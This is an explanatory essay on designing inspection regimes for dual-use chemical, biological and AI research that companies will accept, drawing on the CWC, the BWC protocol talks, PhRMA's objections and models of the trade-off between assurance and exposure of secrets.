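# Designing verification regimes for dual-use research that firms will accept

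## Dual-use research and the treaties that govern it

Dual-use research can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes, so the activity alone does not reveal its intent. The term also covers materials and equipment. Writers on arms control first applied it mainly to nuclear technology, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes a later shift of attention to biology and information technology. Several treaties are meant to keep dual-use work out of weapons without restricting its peaceful uses. Two that affect private industry are the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which has a standing inspectorate, and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which has none. They differ largely in verification, the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party keeps an agreed rule.

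Chlorine is the standard example of a dual-use chemical. Waterworks use it to disinfect water and manufacturers use it to make plastics, but it also injures the lungs, causing them to fill with fluid, and armies used it as a weapon in the First World War. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Its *What is a Chemical Weapon?* lists chlorine as a choking agent alongside phosgene, which is also an ingredient of ordinary commercial products.

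In biology, the usual example of dual-use equipment is the fermenter, a vessel in which microbes multiply under controlled conditions. Tucker (1998) points out in *Strengthening the BWC* that growing a weapon agent takes essentially the same equipment that companies use to make vaccines, antibiotics, vitamins, and even beer and yogurt. The size of a plant also gives little indication of whether it makes biological weapons. A militarily useful stock of mustard gas or sarin runs to many tons and needs a large plant, but a few kilograms of a biological agent can be enough, and a small fermenter can produce that within weeks.

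A cluster of specialised chips is an example of dual-use technology in artificial intelligence. Developers use such clusters to train AI models by running huge amounts of data through the chips until the model performs well. The same cluster could train a model that a future agreement permits or one that it restricts, and the two jobs might look much the same from outside the building. For this reason, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) group AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology in *Governing dual-use technologies*, and study the treaties on those older technologies for lessons.

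### Banning purposes instead of substances

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) define what they ban by its purpose, because a ban on chlorine or fermenters would close down much of modern industry. Arms control lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion.

Article I of the BWC forbids states to hold any biological agent or toxin whose kind and amount cannot be justified by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), reproduces the article. The CWC instead counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons, except those intended for a permitted purpose, provided that their types and quantities fit that purpose.

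The convention permits four kinds of purpose: peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as fuels; and law enforcement. The type of chemical must also be consistent with the purpose. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the convention gives the example of police who want to catch escaping prisoners. They may not use nerve gas, even though law enforcement is a permitted purpose.

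The CWC's lists of chemicals, known as schedules, determine which chemicals the verification measures apply to. Newcomers often mistake them for a list of banned substances. Any chemical made to poison people is a weapon, even if it appears on no schedule, and legitimate factories can hold scheduled chemicals without those chemicals counting as weapons.

The main argument for the criterion is that it does not go out of date. Nobody in 1972 could have listed the organisms that genetic engineering would make possible. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit organisation, argues that even pathogens designed with AI fall under the BWC without amendment, because the treaty's prohibitions depend on use rather than technology.

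The argument against a broad ban is that it is vague. When states negotiated over inspections for the BWC in the 1990s, the Russian delegation held that inspectors could not make objective findings without definitions of banned agents, activities and quantities. Most other delegations answered that any list would be incomplete, that legitimate quantities differ from one country's programme to another's, and that a violator would exploit whatever the definitions left out. Tucker suggested keeping the ban broad and drawing up lists only for practical matters, such as which sites a state has to report. The CWC already worked in roughly this way. This seems the better answer, because an omission from a reporting list weakens the checking but an omission from the ban makes the weapon legal.

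But it does not fully remove the Russian complaint, because somebody still has to decide what a given activity is for. For example, a manufacturer of vaccine against botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, first makes a large quantity of live toxin and inactivates it with formaldehyde only late in the process. An inspector who arrived before that step would find a plant full of toxin, as in a weapons programme. Instruments cannot show what the toxin is for, so the inspector has to infer intent from whether the type and amount of material make sense for the company's stated purpose. The evidence is in production records, orders, process descriptions and staff explanations, much of which a company would rather keep confidential.

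### What the two treaties require, and who checks

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has been in force since 1997. Its members undertake never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, make military preparations for using them, or help anyone else, including a corporation, do what the treaty forbids states to do. They must also destroy any chemical weapons and weapons factories they have. The treaty had 193 member states in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance. It consists of a conference of all the members, an Executive Council of 41 of them, and a Technical Secretariat, the international staff responsible for verification. Its inspectors oversee the destruction of declared weapons and also visit commercial chemical plants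 that have never been involved with weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons. Its members agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological weapons, or to transfer them to others. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) counts 189 states parties. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified the treaty, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have not signed it.

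No organisation checks compliance with the BWC as the OPCW does for chemicals. The convention's secretariat has four posts, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit's background document (2025) describes its work as mainly administrative. Members have agreed since 1986 to exchange yearly reports on subjects such as high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes and vaccine plants, but as of September 2025 the most reports submitted in any year was 113, well short of the full membership. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members, including Russia and the United States, holds a veto. When the treaty was 23 years old, Tucker noted that the Council had never opened an investigation.

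The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while a party to the BWC, and as Wasil and colleagues recount, the world learned of it from defectors. Negotiations on a protocol that would have added inspections to the treaty began in 1995 and collapsed in 2001. Since 2023 a working group that decides by consensus has been looking at verification again, along with six other topics. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva, put the provisionally agreed share of the group's draft report at 90.6 per cent in August 2026. It also recorded objections from Iran and Russia in recent sessions and American questions about the words "legally binding" in the passages on verification. The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027.

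Inspection regimes for dual-use industry combine three basic tools:

- A declaration is a report that a state must file on relevant sites and activities, including those of companies.
- A routine visit is an inspection that needs no accusation; negotiators in the BWC talks called it a non-challenge visit.
- A challenge inspection follows an allegation that a party has broken the treaty, and can go to sites that nobody declared.

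The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) provides for declarations, routine inspections and challenge inspections. Under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the closest equivalent to declarations is the yearly reports, and there is no inspectorate to check them. These tools depend on one another to some extent. Supporters of routine visits in the BWC talks wanted them partly to check whether declarations were accurate. They doubted that challenge inspections could do this, because a formal accusation is politically difficult and therefore rare.

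### Why companies matter to a treaty between states

The CWC and the BWC bind only states, so their prohibitions reach companies and their staff through national law. Each state must forbid on its own territory what the treaty forbids the state itself to do. The Harvard Sussex Program, an academic programme on chemical and biological arms control, notes that the CWC goes further and expressly requires criminal laws, which must also cover a country's nationals abroad. The Government of India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000) applies even to the foreign branches and subsidiaries of Indian companies.

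A company's opinion of the treaty matters a good deal in practice, even though it is formally irrelevant. Companies own most of the sites, and their staff are the people who can explain why a tank is the size it is or why a batch was thrown away. They also know which facts about a site are commercially sensitive, while a government drafting inspection rules can only guess. These facts are called confidential business information, meaning knowledge whose commercial value depends on competitors not having it.

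Companies can also influence the treaty itself before it binds anyone. They can lobby a government while it decides what its negotiators may agree to, and again at ratification, when a state formally accepts a treaty it has signed. In the United States, ratification requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so an industry that persuades slightly more than a third of them can block a treaty, while one that lobbies in favour can give hesitant senators a reason to vote yes.

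The American drug industry used the earlier of these openings. In September 1997 representatives of its leading trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), met staff of the National Security Council, the president's security advisory body. For nearly three years the US government had been unable to settle its position on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). PhRMA insisted on a position that would protect the industry's proprietary information.

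Industry's influence in this episode is easy to overstate. The Departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce already wanted a less intrusive regime, partly to shield military and biodefence work, and the confrontation with Iraq over weapons inspections finally broke the deadlock in January 1998. Still, industry also wanted a less intrusive regime, so anyone who favoured stricter inspections had to overcome both industry and the departments.

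### Grades of acceptance

To say that firms "accept" inspection can mean quite different things, and it helps to separate three grades.

The highest grade of acceptance is active support. A company or trade association at this grade argues for the regime in public, lends experts to the people drafting it, and may open a plant for a trial inspection to test procedures before they become binding. The next grade is tolerance. The company would not have proposed the regime and may complain about the cost, but it does not campaign against ratification, and it answers inspectors' questions in good faith. The lowest grade is compliance under legal compulsion, in which the company lets inspectors in because the law would punish a refusal and gives them only what the law demands. Opposition, in which a firm works to prevent or repeal the rules, falls outside the scale.

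Governments can compel companies to answer inspectors, just as tax authorities audit taxpayers without their approval. This works when the records contain a definite answer, such as how many tons of a chemical left a plant last year. It works less well when inspectors need to know what an activity is for, because they then rely on explanations that no statute can specify in advance, and a company's lawyers can delay or narrow an answer without breaking any law. Compulsion also requires a law, and companies can press their views while legislators are still writing it.

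A firm may accept one verification tool and reject another. PhRMA, for example, was prepared to accept challenge inspections in the BWC protocol if three-quarters of the future inspection body's executive council had to approve each one. Under that rule, the council would need probable cause to suspect a violation, and the industry assumed that a legitimate commercial plant would never provide it. But PhRMA sided with the departments that opposed all random visits.

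### The vocabulary of AI development

No treaty yet provides for inspections of AI companies, and AI developers have no fermenters or storage tanks to inspect. Four terms describe what they have instead.

Training is how developers produce an AI model. The model begins as a very large set of numbers with arbitrary values. Chips run data through it, measure how far its output falls short of what the developer wants, and adjust the numbers slightly. They repeat this an enormous number of times. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of chips and can last months.

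The numbers that remain after training are the model weights, which make up the trained model and are stored as an ordinary but very large computer file. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without repeating the training. A chemical company can show an inspector its reactor without giving the reactor away, but an AI company that let its weights leave the building would lose control of its product.

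Compute means the chips used to train and run AI models, or the computing work those chips do. One can count it in chips or in arithmetic operations, and the chips are physical objects that fill buildings and draw a great deal of electricity. Compute is therefore the part of AI development most like the facilities and stockpiles covered by the older treaties.

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable AI models. Like chemical and drug manufacturers in the 1990s, they are private owners of the sites, expertise and secrets that a verification regime would affect.

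Whether AI inspectors would face the same problem of intent depends on what an agreement prohibits. A rule modelled on the general-purpose criterion would ban training for certain purposes, so inspectors would again have to work out what a developer meant to do. Under a cap on the compute used in any one training run, they would only have to measure compute. The cap would be easier to check, but it would catch some harmless large models and miss some harmful small ones.

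## Why more assurance means more exposure

An inspector can tell what a fermenter is for from its production records, but a competitor could use the same records to learn how to run one. Governments face the same problem when they open military sites to a rival, and political scientists have studied it more closely for governments than for companies. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) sets out the argument that several later writers build on.

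### The argument about states

Coe and Vaynman note that military spending took about 2.2 per cent of the world's output in 2016. Two rivals that cut back together could keep the same balance between them for less money, but they rarely do so. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can let its rival inspect it. Enough inspectors in enough places would detect cheating at once, so neither side would have to trust the other.

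States don't do this, they argue, because access reveals more than whether a state is complying. Inspectors who check a base for banned missiles also learn how the base is laid out and defended, which would be useful in a war. More access makes cheating easier to detect, but it also makes the inspected state less secure. If one side needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely give, they cannot agree, even when both want a deal and neither means to cheat.

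Iraq is a stark example. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and it still obstructed inspectors. The Special Security Office, which hid the weapons programmes, also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspectors had good reason to ask about both. But the United States was helping Saddam's opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so even an honest inspection of the palaces could have helped to get him killed. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had something to hide. Similarly, a company may keep an inspector out of a laboratory that contains nothing illegal.

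### The core of the model

In Coe and Vaynman's formal model, one state might arm and another might monitor it, though an appendix shows that the main results hold when both can arm. The two states bargain over a disputed stake in repeated rounds. In each round, the first state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to attempt to arm at cost k, with probability λ of success. Its rival sees a successful attempt immediately and detects an unsuccessful one with probability τ, which is higher if the first state has opened itself to monitoring.

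Under a deal, the state that could arm holds back and gets better terms in return. In slightly shortened notation, secret cheating does not pay if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. G is how much better off the state would be with the new weapons than if its rival caught and punished it. On the left, S is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance. The square bracket is the chance that a state that cheats loses the reward, either because the attempt succeeds and becomes obvious or because monitoring catches it. δ is below 1 and discounts later payoffs.

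Solving the condition for τ gives the lowest chance of detection that would deter cheating. This minimum is higher for weapons that a state could build quickly or that would greatly shift the balance of power. If spies and satellites already provide that chance of detection, states can do without inspections. The great powers did so for battleships between the world wars, because battleships took years to build and usually stood in open yards.

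If the arming state has to open up to inspectors, there is a maximum level of access that security allows, as well as a minimum needed to deter cheating. The more the monitoring state learns, the more it could gain by attacking or out-arming the arming state, which could itself expel the inspectors and arm openly. Above the maximum, what the two states could get by breaking the deal adds up to more than there is to share, so no division of the stakes keeps both of them in it. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Suppose deterrence needs a 60 per cent chance of detection. If security allows enough access for an 80 per cent chance, negotiators can settle anywhere between the two. If it allows only enough for 40 per cent, no level of access will work.

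In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat and even if monitoring was imperfect. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles fits this part of the theory well. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but Washington then realised that it could not accept them on its own soil. It later proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The two governments signed even though the Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations.

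The floor is less objective than the algebra suggests. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on verifying limits on AI, Daley (2026) recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could tolerate, and no seismologist had derived either one. Daley argues that opponents of an agreement can keep raising the standard by treating every conceivable evasion as disqualifying. Coe and Vaynman's account is that opponents have this power only because the inspections that would satisfy them are dangerous to accept. That is convincing for Iraq but less so for the test ban, because the added exposure from four more visits a year probably would not have been enough on its own to prevent a treaty.

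### Two properties of a technology

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) scored 24 kinds of weapon technology on two variables to find out which make this problem worst.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly an owner could convert it. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need to see more to verify compliance. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, inspectors come across more secrets unrelated to the treaty, so the inspected party will accept less access. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control.

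| Technology | Distinguishability | Military integration | Civilian integration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos, 1970s | High | Low | Low | Limits without on-site inspection |
| Chemical plants | Low | Low | High | Treaty with inspections |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | Low | Low | High | Treaty without inspections |
| AI data centres | Low for purpose, higher for size | Rising | High | No treaty yet |

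How easily a technology's military and civilian uses can be told apart may change over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as military missiles, and the Americans wanted to inspect both. By the early 1970s the military missiles were going into underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and limits on long-range missiles followed.

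The chemical and biological rows are harder for the theory to explain because they have identical scores but different results. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to whose concerns prevailed. The chemical industry was used to domestic regulation, and by the 1990s its technology was mature enough that an inspector would see few secrets of much use to a competitor. Biotechnology companies were in the middle of a research boom and guarded their discoveries closely. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on how much a particular company would lose if a particular fact got out, which neither variable measures.

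The AI row is partly a forecast. Vaynman and Volpe left computing hardware out of their main data because it is not itself a weapon, but in their appendix they rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They expect AI to fall into the dead zone, since signs of military use would lie deep in the software, and they suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. They acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage. Daley places large computing clusters between silos and fermenters because their purpose is hard to see, although they are conspicuous and depend on a concentrated supply of chips.

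Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism seems justified for a ban on military training runs. A cap on compute would largely remove the need to distinguish military from civilian uses, but verifying it would still risk exposing secrets.

### From states to companies

Private ownership makes inspection easier for a government. Coe and Vaynman observe that a site owned by a civilian firm with no part in national security is unlikely to contain state secrets. But the site still contains the firm's secrets, so private ownership shifts much of the exposure from the government to a company that isn't a party to the treaty.

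Two simplifications in their model also fail for companies. The model leaves out the cost of running inspections, which is tiny compared with the cost of an arms race or a war, but a company does not weigh its costs against an avoided war. The model also assumes that monitoring never accuses an innocent party, though they note that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain. For a company, a false accusation could also lose it customers.

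A simple inequality, which is an illustration and not a result from the literature, includes these costs. A company has reason to accept inspection if

c + qL + fR ≤ B

Here c is the yearly cost of paperwork, staff time and interrupted production. A secret leaks in a given year with probability q, and L is the company's resulting loss. Inspectors wrongly suspect the company with probability f, and R is the resulting damage to its reputation. B is the yearly benefit, which might be access to markets, knowing that rivals carry the same burden, or protection from an outright ban or liability.

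The figures below are invented. They compare a plant that makes a commodity chemical by a well-known process with a firm whose value lies in one secret.

| | Commodity chemical plant | Firm with one secret |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, c | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Leak, qL | 1% × $2 million = $20,000 | 1% × $500 million = $5 million |
| False suspicion, fR | 0.5% × $10 million = $50,000 | 0.5% × $40 million = $200,000 |
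| Total burden | $220,000 | $5.35 million |
| Benefit, B | $1 million | $2 million |
| Accepts? | Yes | No |

Paying the second firm's inspection costs would barely help a government win it over, because the burden would still be $5.2 million. The firm would accept inspection if the chance of a leak fell from one in 100 to about one in 300. It would also accept the original terms if refusing inspection meant losing $10 million a year in sales.

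The two firms would also disagree about how thorough an inspection should be. Suppose fuller access doubles the chance of a leak to 2 per cent but cuts the chance of a false suspicion to 0.1 per cent, because inspectors can see that nothing is wrong. The chemical plant gains $40,000 from the lower risk of suspicion and loses $20,000 from the higher risk of a leak, so it should ask for the fuller inspection. The other firm gains $160,000 but loses $5 million, so it should oppose fuller access.

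The inequality is crude in at least two ways, and both understate how reluctant the firm with one secret would be. It equates a 1 per cent chance of losing $500 million with a $5 million bill, but a firm that could not survive the loss would pay more than $5 million to avoid the risk. It also covers only one year, whereas a 1 per cent yearly risk grows to nearly 10 per cent over a decade. A frontier developer resembles that firm in some respects, since its model weights are a secret of this kind, but its benefit could also be very large if the alternative were a ban on training.

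### Filterability, and the problem of better analysis

The risk to a firm with one valuable secret therefore depends almost entirely on the chance of a leak. Daley proposes a design requirement he calls filterability, which bears directly on that chance. His example is an agreement under which the United States and China must each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let monitors follow it. To check whether a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they connect, how busy they are, and what they are computing. The answers could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, which facilities do national security work, and how a developer organises its most valuable process.

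A filterable system would use technical and institutional means to separate the answer about compliance from all other information. It would also let the inspected party check what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. An inspector's promise to ignore unrelated information would not make a system filterable. Daley calls it conjecture whether anyone can build such a system for frontier compute that would hold against a hostile state. He cites research that measured and reduced leakage, but only in six narrow verification tasks rather than a whole regime.

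He warns that data that look harmless may be revealing when analyzed. Even if a developer hands over only regular attestations (signed statements from its hardware that it has stayed within the rules), a long enough series may reveal the timing of its experiments. Records of chip outages may show how reliable its equipment is. Someone who combined these with data on power consumption, satellite images, hiring and publications might work out when the next model is due. A monitor that kept the data could also analyze them years later with better AI systems, so the developer has to guess what future tools will be able to do.

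Daley thinks this can become self-reinforcing. A company or state that fears such inferences hands over less information, which leaves the monitor less certain, so the monitor asks for more. Better analysis helps catch violations, but it also gives the inspected party more to fear, so a technically stronger monitor can find it harder to reach an agreement.

He gives no example in which the whole cycle happened, and the negotiators of the 1987 missile treaty did the opposite by narrowing the access and accepting some remaining doubt. Stored data about commercial secrets also loses value, since a training method worth a great deal today may be common knowledge in a few years. Even so, the worry seems well founded for information that stays sensitive, such as the location and capacity of facilities that do military work.

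### Whether instruments can remove the trade-off

Technology has eased the trade-off before, though researchers disagree about how much it helped. Coe and Vaynman attribute the missile limits of the 1970s to better satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles without entering its territory. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American satellites had already identified the main Soviet space facilities by 1962. They think the decisive change was that missiles had come to look different from space rockets. If they are right, better sensors are of limited use when permitted and forbidden activities look alike.

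*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) distinguishes two ways that verification can expose secrets. Sometimes the fact that proves compliance is the secret. A state that lets a rival verify that its bases hold no banned weapons has to disclose where the bases are, which gives the rival a list of targets, and no instrument can prevent that. In other cases the danger comes from additional information that inspectors pick up, and an instrument can limit what they see. For nuclear warheads, for example, researchers have worked on zero-knowledge proofs, which can confirm that two objects match without revealing their design.

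Rules on AI could differ in how much they require firms to reveal. A duty to declare a large training run in advance discloses its timing to the monitor, because the timing is part of what the firm must report. A treaty body can at most keep that information from competitors. To check compliance with a cap on the size of a run, the monitor needs to learn only whether the run exceeds the cap.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that technology can do most of the verification. It describes six largely independent layers. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use devices attached to the chips from outside, and the rest rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. In the technical layers, machines would examine the sensitive data so that inspectors need not see it. Each layer, fully developed,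 could verify compliance on its own. This answers Daley's cycle well, because a monitor with doubts about one layer could consult another instead of demanding more of the company's data. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* similarly concludes from the history of nuclear agreements that, with enough preparation, the difficulties would be no greater than those states have managed before.

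Baker and colleagues acknowledge that parties could probably get around the chip-based layers and the attached devices until research advances substantially, and that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. Whistleblowing and interviews are closer to ready, but their effectiveness is uncertain, and an employee who talks to an inspector could reveal secrets that no device can filter out.

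A narrow instrument, such as a device that reports only yes or no, reduces the chance of a leak. But if it wrongly reports a violation, the firm may have to clear its name by opening the records that the device was protecting. A firm would therefore want to know the false alarm rate as well as the leak rate before it agreed.

Neither rate would need to be zero. The hypothetical firm with one secret refuses at a leak risk of one in 100 but accepts at roughly one in 300, which is much easier for engineers to achieve than perfect secrecy. The firm would still need evidence that the risk is that low, which can come only from building the instruments and letting skilled attackers try to break them.

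## What companies fear from inspections

When governments proposed to inspect companies in the 1990s, the companies feared that inspections would leak confidential business information, damage their reputations, cost money and disrupt operations, and lead to new regulation or liability. A leak is the greatest danger for a firm with one valuable secret.

### Four kinds of harm

A company loses confidential business information when a competitor obtains something the competitor would otherwise have had to discover or buy. Tucker cites the engineered microorganism that produces human insulin, whose DNA sequences had been valued at more than $1 billion. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000) reproduces a 1999 warning from Congress that losing a single bacterial strain during an inspection could cost a company billions.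 These figures describe what the organism is worth. A company would probably lose less if a sample leaked, because a thief would still need a factory, regulatory approval and a way around any patents, but the company could never make the information secret again.

An inspection can damage a company's reputation even if inspectors learn nothing confidential. *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections* (Brock 2000), a report to Congress by its audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), covers the first seven US companies inspected under the convention. One industry official told the GAO that the worst case would be a minor technical error followed by a headline saying that the company had failed a chemical weapons inspection. Another company did not publicise its inspection because neighbours already objected to having the plant near their houses.

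Direct costs are easier to measure. The seven companies reported spending between $6,000 and $107,000 each. Staff time was the main cost they had in common, but two companies also hired outside lawyers, and one stopped production for safety reasons and included the lost business in its figure.

New regulation can affect companies that inspectors never visit. In a July 1998 position paper, quoted in BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011*, the drug manufacturers' association PhRMA warned of regulatory expenses that would affect the price and availability of medicines. US rules for CWC inspections add a small burden of this kind by requiring each inspected company to report within 90 days what the inspection cost. Roger Majak, an assistant secretary of commerce, told a September 2000 hearing that his department had not specified how to calculate the figure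 because a standard method would have forced some companies to set up new accounting systems (House Committee on Government Reform, *The Biological Weapon Convention*, 2001). Majak also believed that some manufacturers had redesigned their processes to avoid making controlled chemicals they did not really need. Brock told the same hearing that some companies hired lawyers because of the possible legal consequences of an inspection.

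### What the drug manufacturers asked for

In May 1996 PhRMA's executive committee approved a statement that supported the BWC's goals and accepted that a protocol could reduce the threat from biological weapons. PhRMA then set out its conditions in a white paper, which Tucker summarises. It wanted to allow only challenge inspections, approved by a three-quarters vote on probable cause. The company being inspected would have the final say on what was proprietary, and therefore on what information the inspectors received. The inspected state would also have to accept each inspector.

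In *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests*, Woollett (1998) presented PhRMA's case for a regime based on due process and the presumption of innocence. By 2000 the association was also willing to support voluntary educational visits, as well as declarations that contained no confidential business information.

The three-quarters voting rule was strict. It would have required 39 votes on the 51-member council proposed in 2001, compared with 26 for a simple majority. But the company's final say was probably a more serious obstacle to verification, because a violator would have had the same right as an honest firm to declare the relevant records proprietary.

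PhRMA's main opponent in this debate was the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a non-profit group with its own working party on biological weapons. Despite their public dispute, both supported annual declarations, challenge inspections and managed access. Under managed access, inspectors and the inspected side negotiate limits on what inspectors see, and the inspected side must try to answer their questions by other means. The two groups also proposed joint safeguards for US law. But Klotz and colleagues, who came from both organisations, could not agree on routine visits. FAS thought them essential, while the industry thought their value did not justify the risk to secrets and reputations.

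### The case against routine visits

PhRMA argued that visits to declared sites were unlikely to detect or deter violations. Governments that agreed, including the United States and Japan, expected a violator to work at a secret site. They also thought a reasonably sophisticated violator could use a declared plant without inspectors noticing. Majak pointed out that modern biological plants can sterilise themselves completely within hours.

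Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, who chaired the FAS working party, replied that the visits were never meant to catch every violator. In *Allergic Reaction*, she cites Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA, who thought a commercial plant would be the ideal cover for a weapons programme because it could buy equipment and materials without attracting attention. If the plant might receive a visit, the violator would have to move the work to a secret site and hide the activity itself as well as its purpose. Donald Mahley, the chief US negotiator, made a similar argument at the 2000 hearing and nodded when the chairman summed it up as "it won't do much, but it's better than nothing".

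Both sides cited Iraq. UN inspectors there found from records that the government could not account for 17 tons of imported bacterial growth medium, which was strong circumstantial evidence of a weapons programme. But in *An Impractical Protocol*, Zelicoff, a Sandia National Laboratories scientist and former US delegate to the protocol talks, notes that these inspectors could go anywhere without notice and that their successive heads still regretted failing to uncover the programme's full extent. On this evidence, PhRMA was probably right that a short visit would seldom detect a violation. Its argument about deterrence was weaker, because having to give up a convenient site already hinders a violator. But that benefit is hard to demonstrate to the company hosting the visit. An industry source complained to Seachrist, a reporter for the trade publication BioWorld, that nobody had given companies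 a model of how inspections would help.

PhRMA's second objection was cost. In *The Strengthened BTWC Protocol*, Dando estimated in 1998 that the future organisation might make about 80 visits a year to sites other than biodefence facilities, or one per country every two years. Dando put the number of declared sites worldwide at 1,600 to 3,200. If the visits were spread evenly, each site would host one every 20 to 40 years. The draft then under negotiation limited the team for each random visit to four or six people, and the visit to 48 hours unless both sides agreed to extend it. Even at $107,000 a visit, the highest figure in the GAO's sample, the cost would average less than $5,500 a year per site.

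The GAO could not audit the companies' figures, and Brock suspected that they were too low. The Commerce Department estimated that a typical inspection cost $54,000. But the sites inspected by then handled the chemicals subject to the strictest inspections, so most other chemical companies could expect to pay less. Dando's estimate assumed that negotiators would keep the list of declared sites short, whereas Mahley said that some earlier proposals would have covered thousands of sites in the United States alone. A longer list would have meant more paperwork, but if the number of visits stayed the same, each site would have been visited less often. Cost therefore seems the weakest of PhRMA's objections.

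The third objection was bad publicity. None of the seven companies in the GAO's study reported any, whether they kept the inspection quiet or discussed it with local people. One company told its neighbours because it thought secrecy would do more damage. Majak thought a protocol could help American firms by confirming that they had nothing to do with biological weapons, especially after a suspicious disease outbreak.

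PhRMA had a stronger case against clarification visits, which would follow up an apparent error or gap in a declaration. Woollett told Tucker that an unfounded allegation could seriously damage a company. The association also feared that a hostile state might request such a visit to harass a company or steal its secrets. But the only compulsory visit PhRMA would accept was a challenge inspection, which starts with an accusation and so threatens a company's reputation more than a random visit does. This preference makes sense only because PhRMA expected that its members would never face one.

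Practice inspections gave conflicting evidence on whether visits would clear honest companies. Between 1994 and 1996, the United States held a series of them at vaccine plants, university laboratories and biodefence sites, using inspectors unfamiliar with the sites. According to Zelicoff, the inspectors were less confident that lawful sites were complying after the visits than before. Vaccine production resembles weapons production until munitions are filled, and laboratories rarely keep central records of their organisms, so honest declarations contained errors that looked deliberate. Schmidt (2001), in *The Power of Prevention*, reports another of Zelicoff's examples, that ordinary laboratory inhalation equipment could be part of a weapons programme and a company cannot prove that it isn't.

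Rosenberg counted 12 trial visits by other countries, half of which involved more than one country or foreign observers. All 12 led to the conclusion that visits would increase confidence in compliance and that companies could protect confidential information. Using American inspectors who were unfamiliar with the sites was a good precaution, but Zelicoff's series of trials in New Mexico was never published, so his conclusion is hard to check. Most of the other trials were run by American allies, many of which already favoured visits. Neither set of results settles the matter, but Zelicoff's explanation of how honest sites come to look suspicious is convincing.

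### How often a suspicion would be right

When violations are rare, even fairly accurate inspectors will mostly suspect innocent companies. Suppose that they visit 1,000 sites, one of which is breaking the treaty. They have a 50 per cent chance of recognising the violator, which is the minimum that Zelicoff says the United States required before it would call a treaty verifiable. They also have a 2 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a lawful site, a figure invented for the example. On average, the results would be:

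| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violator | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lawful sites | 20 | 979 | 999 |
| Total | 20.5 | 979.5 | 1,000 |

With 0.5 expected true detections and 20 false alarms, the chance that a flagged site is guilty is 0.5 divided by 20.5, or about 2.4 per cent. Roughly 40 out of every 41 flags would fall on innocent companies. Perfect detection would raise the chance of guilt only to about 5 per cent, because the 20 false alarms would remain. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, without improving detection, would raise that chance to 33 per cent.

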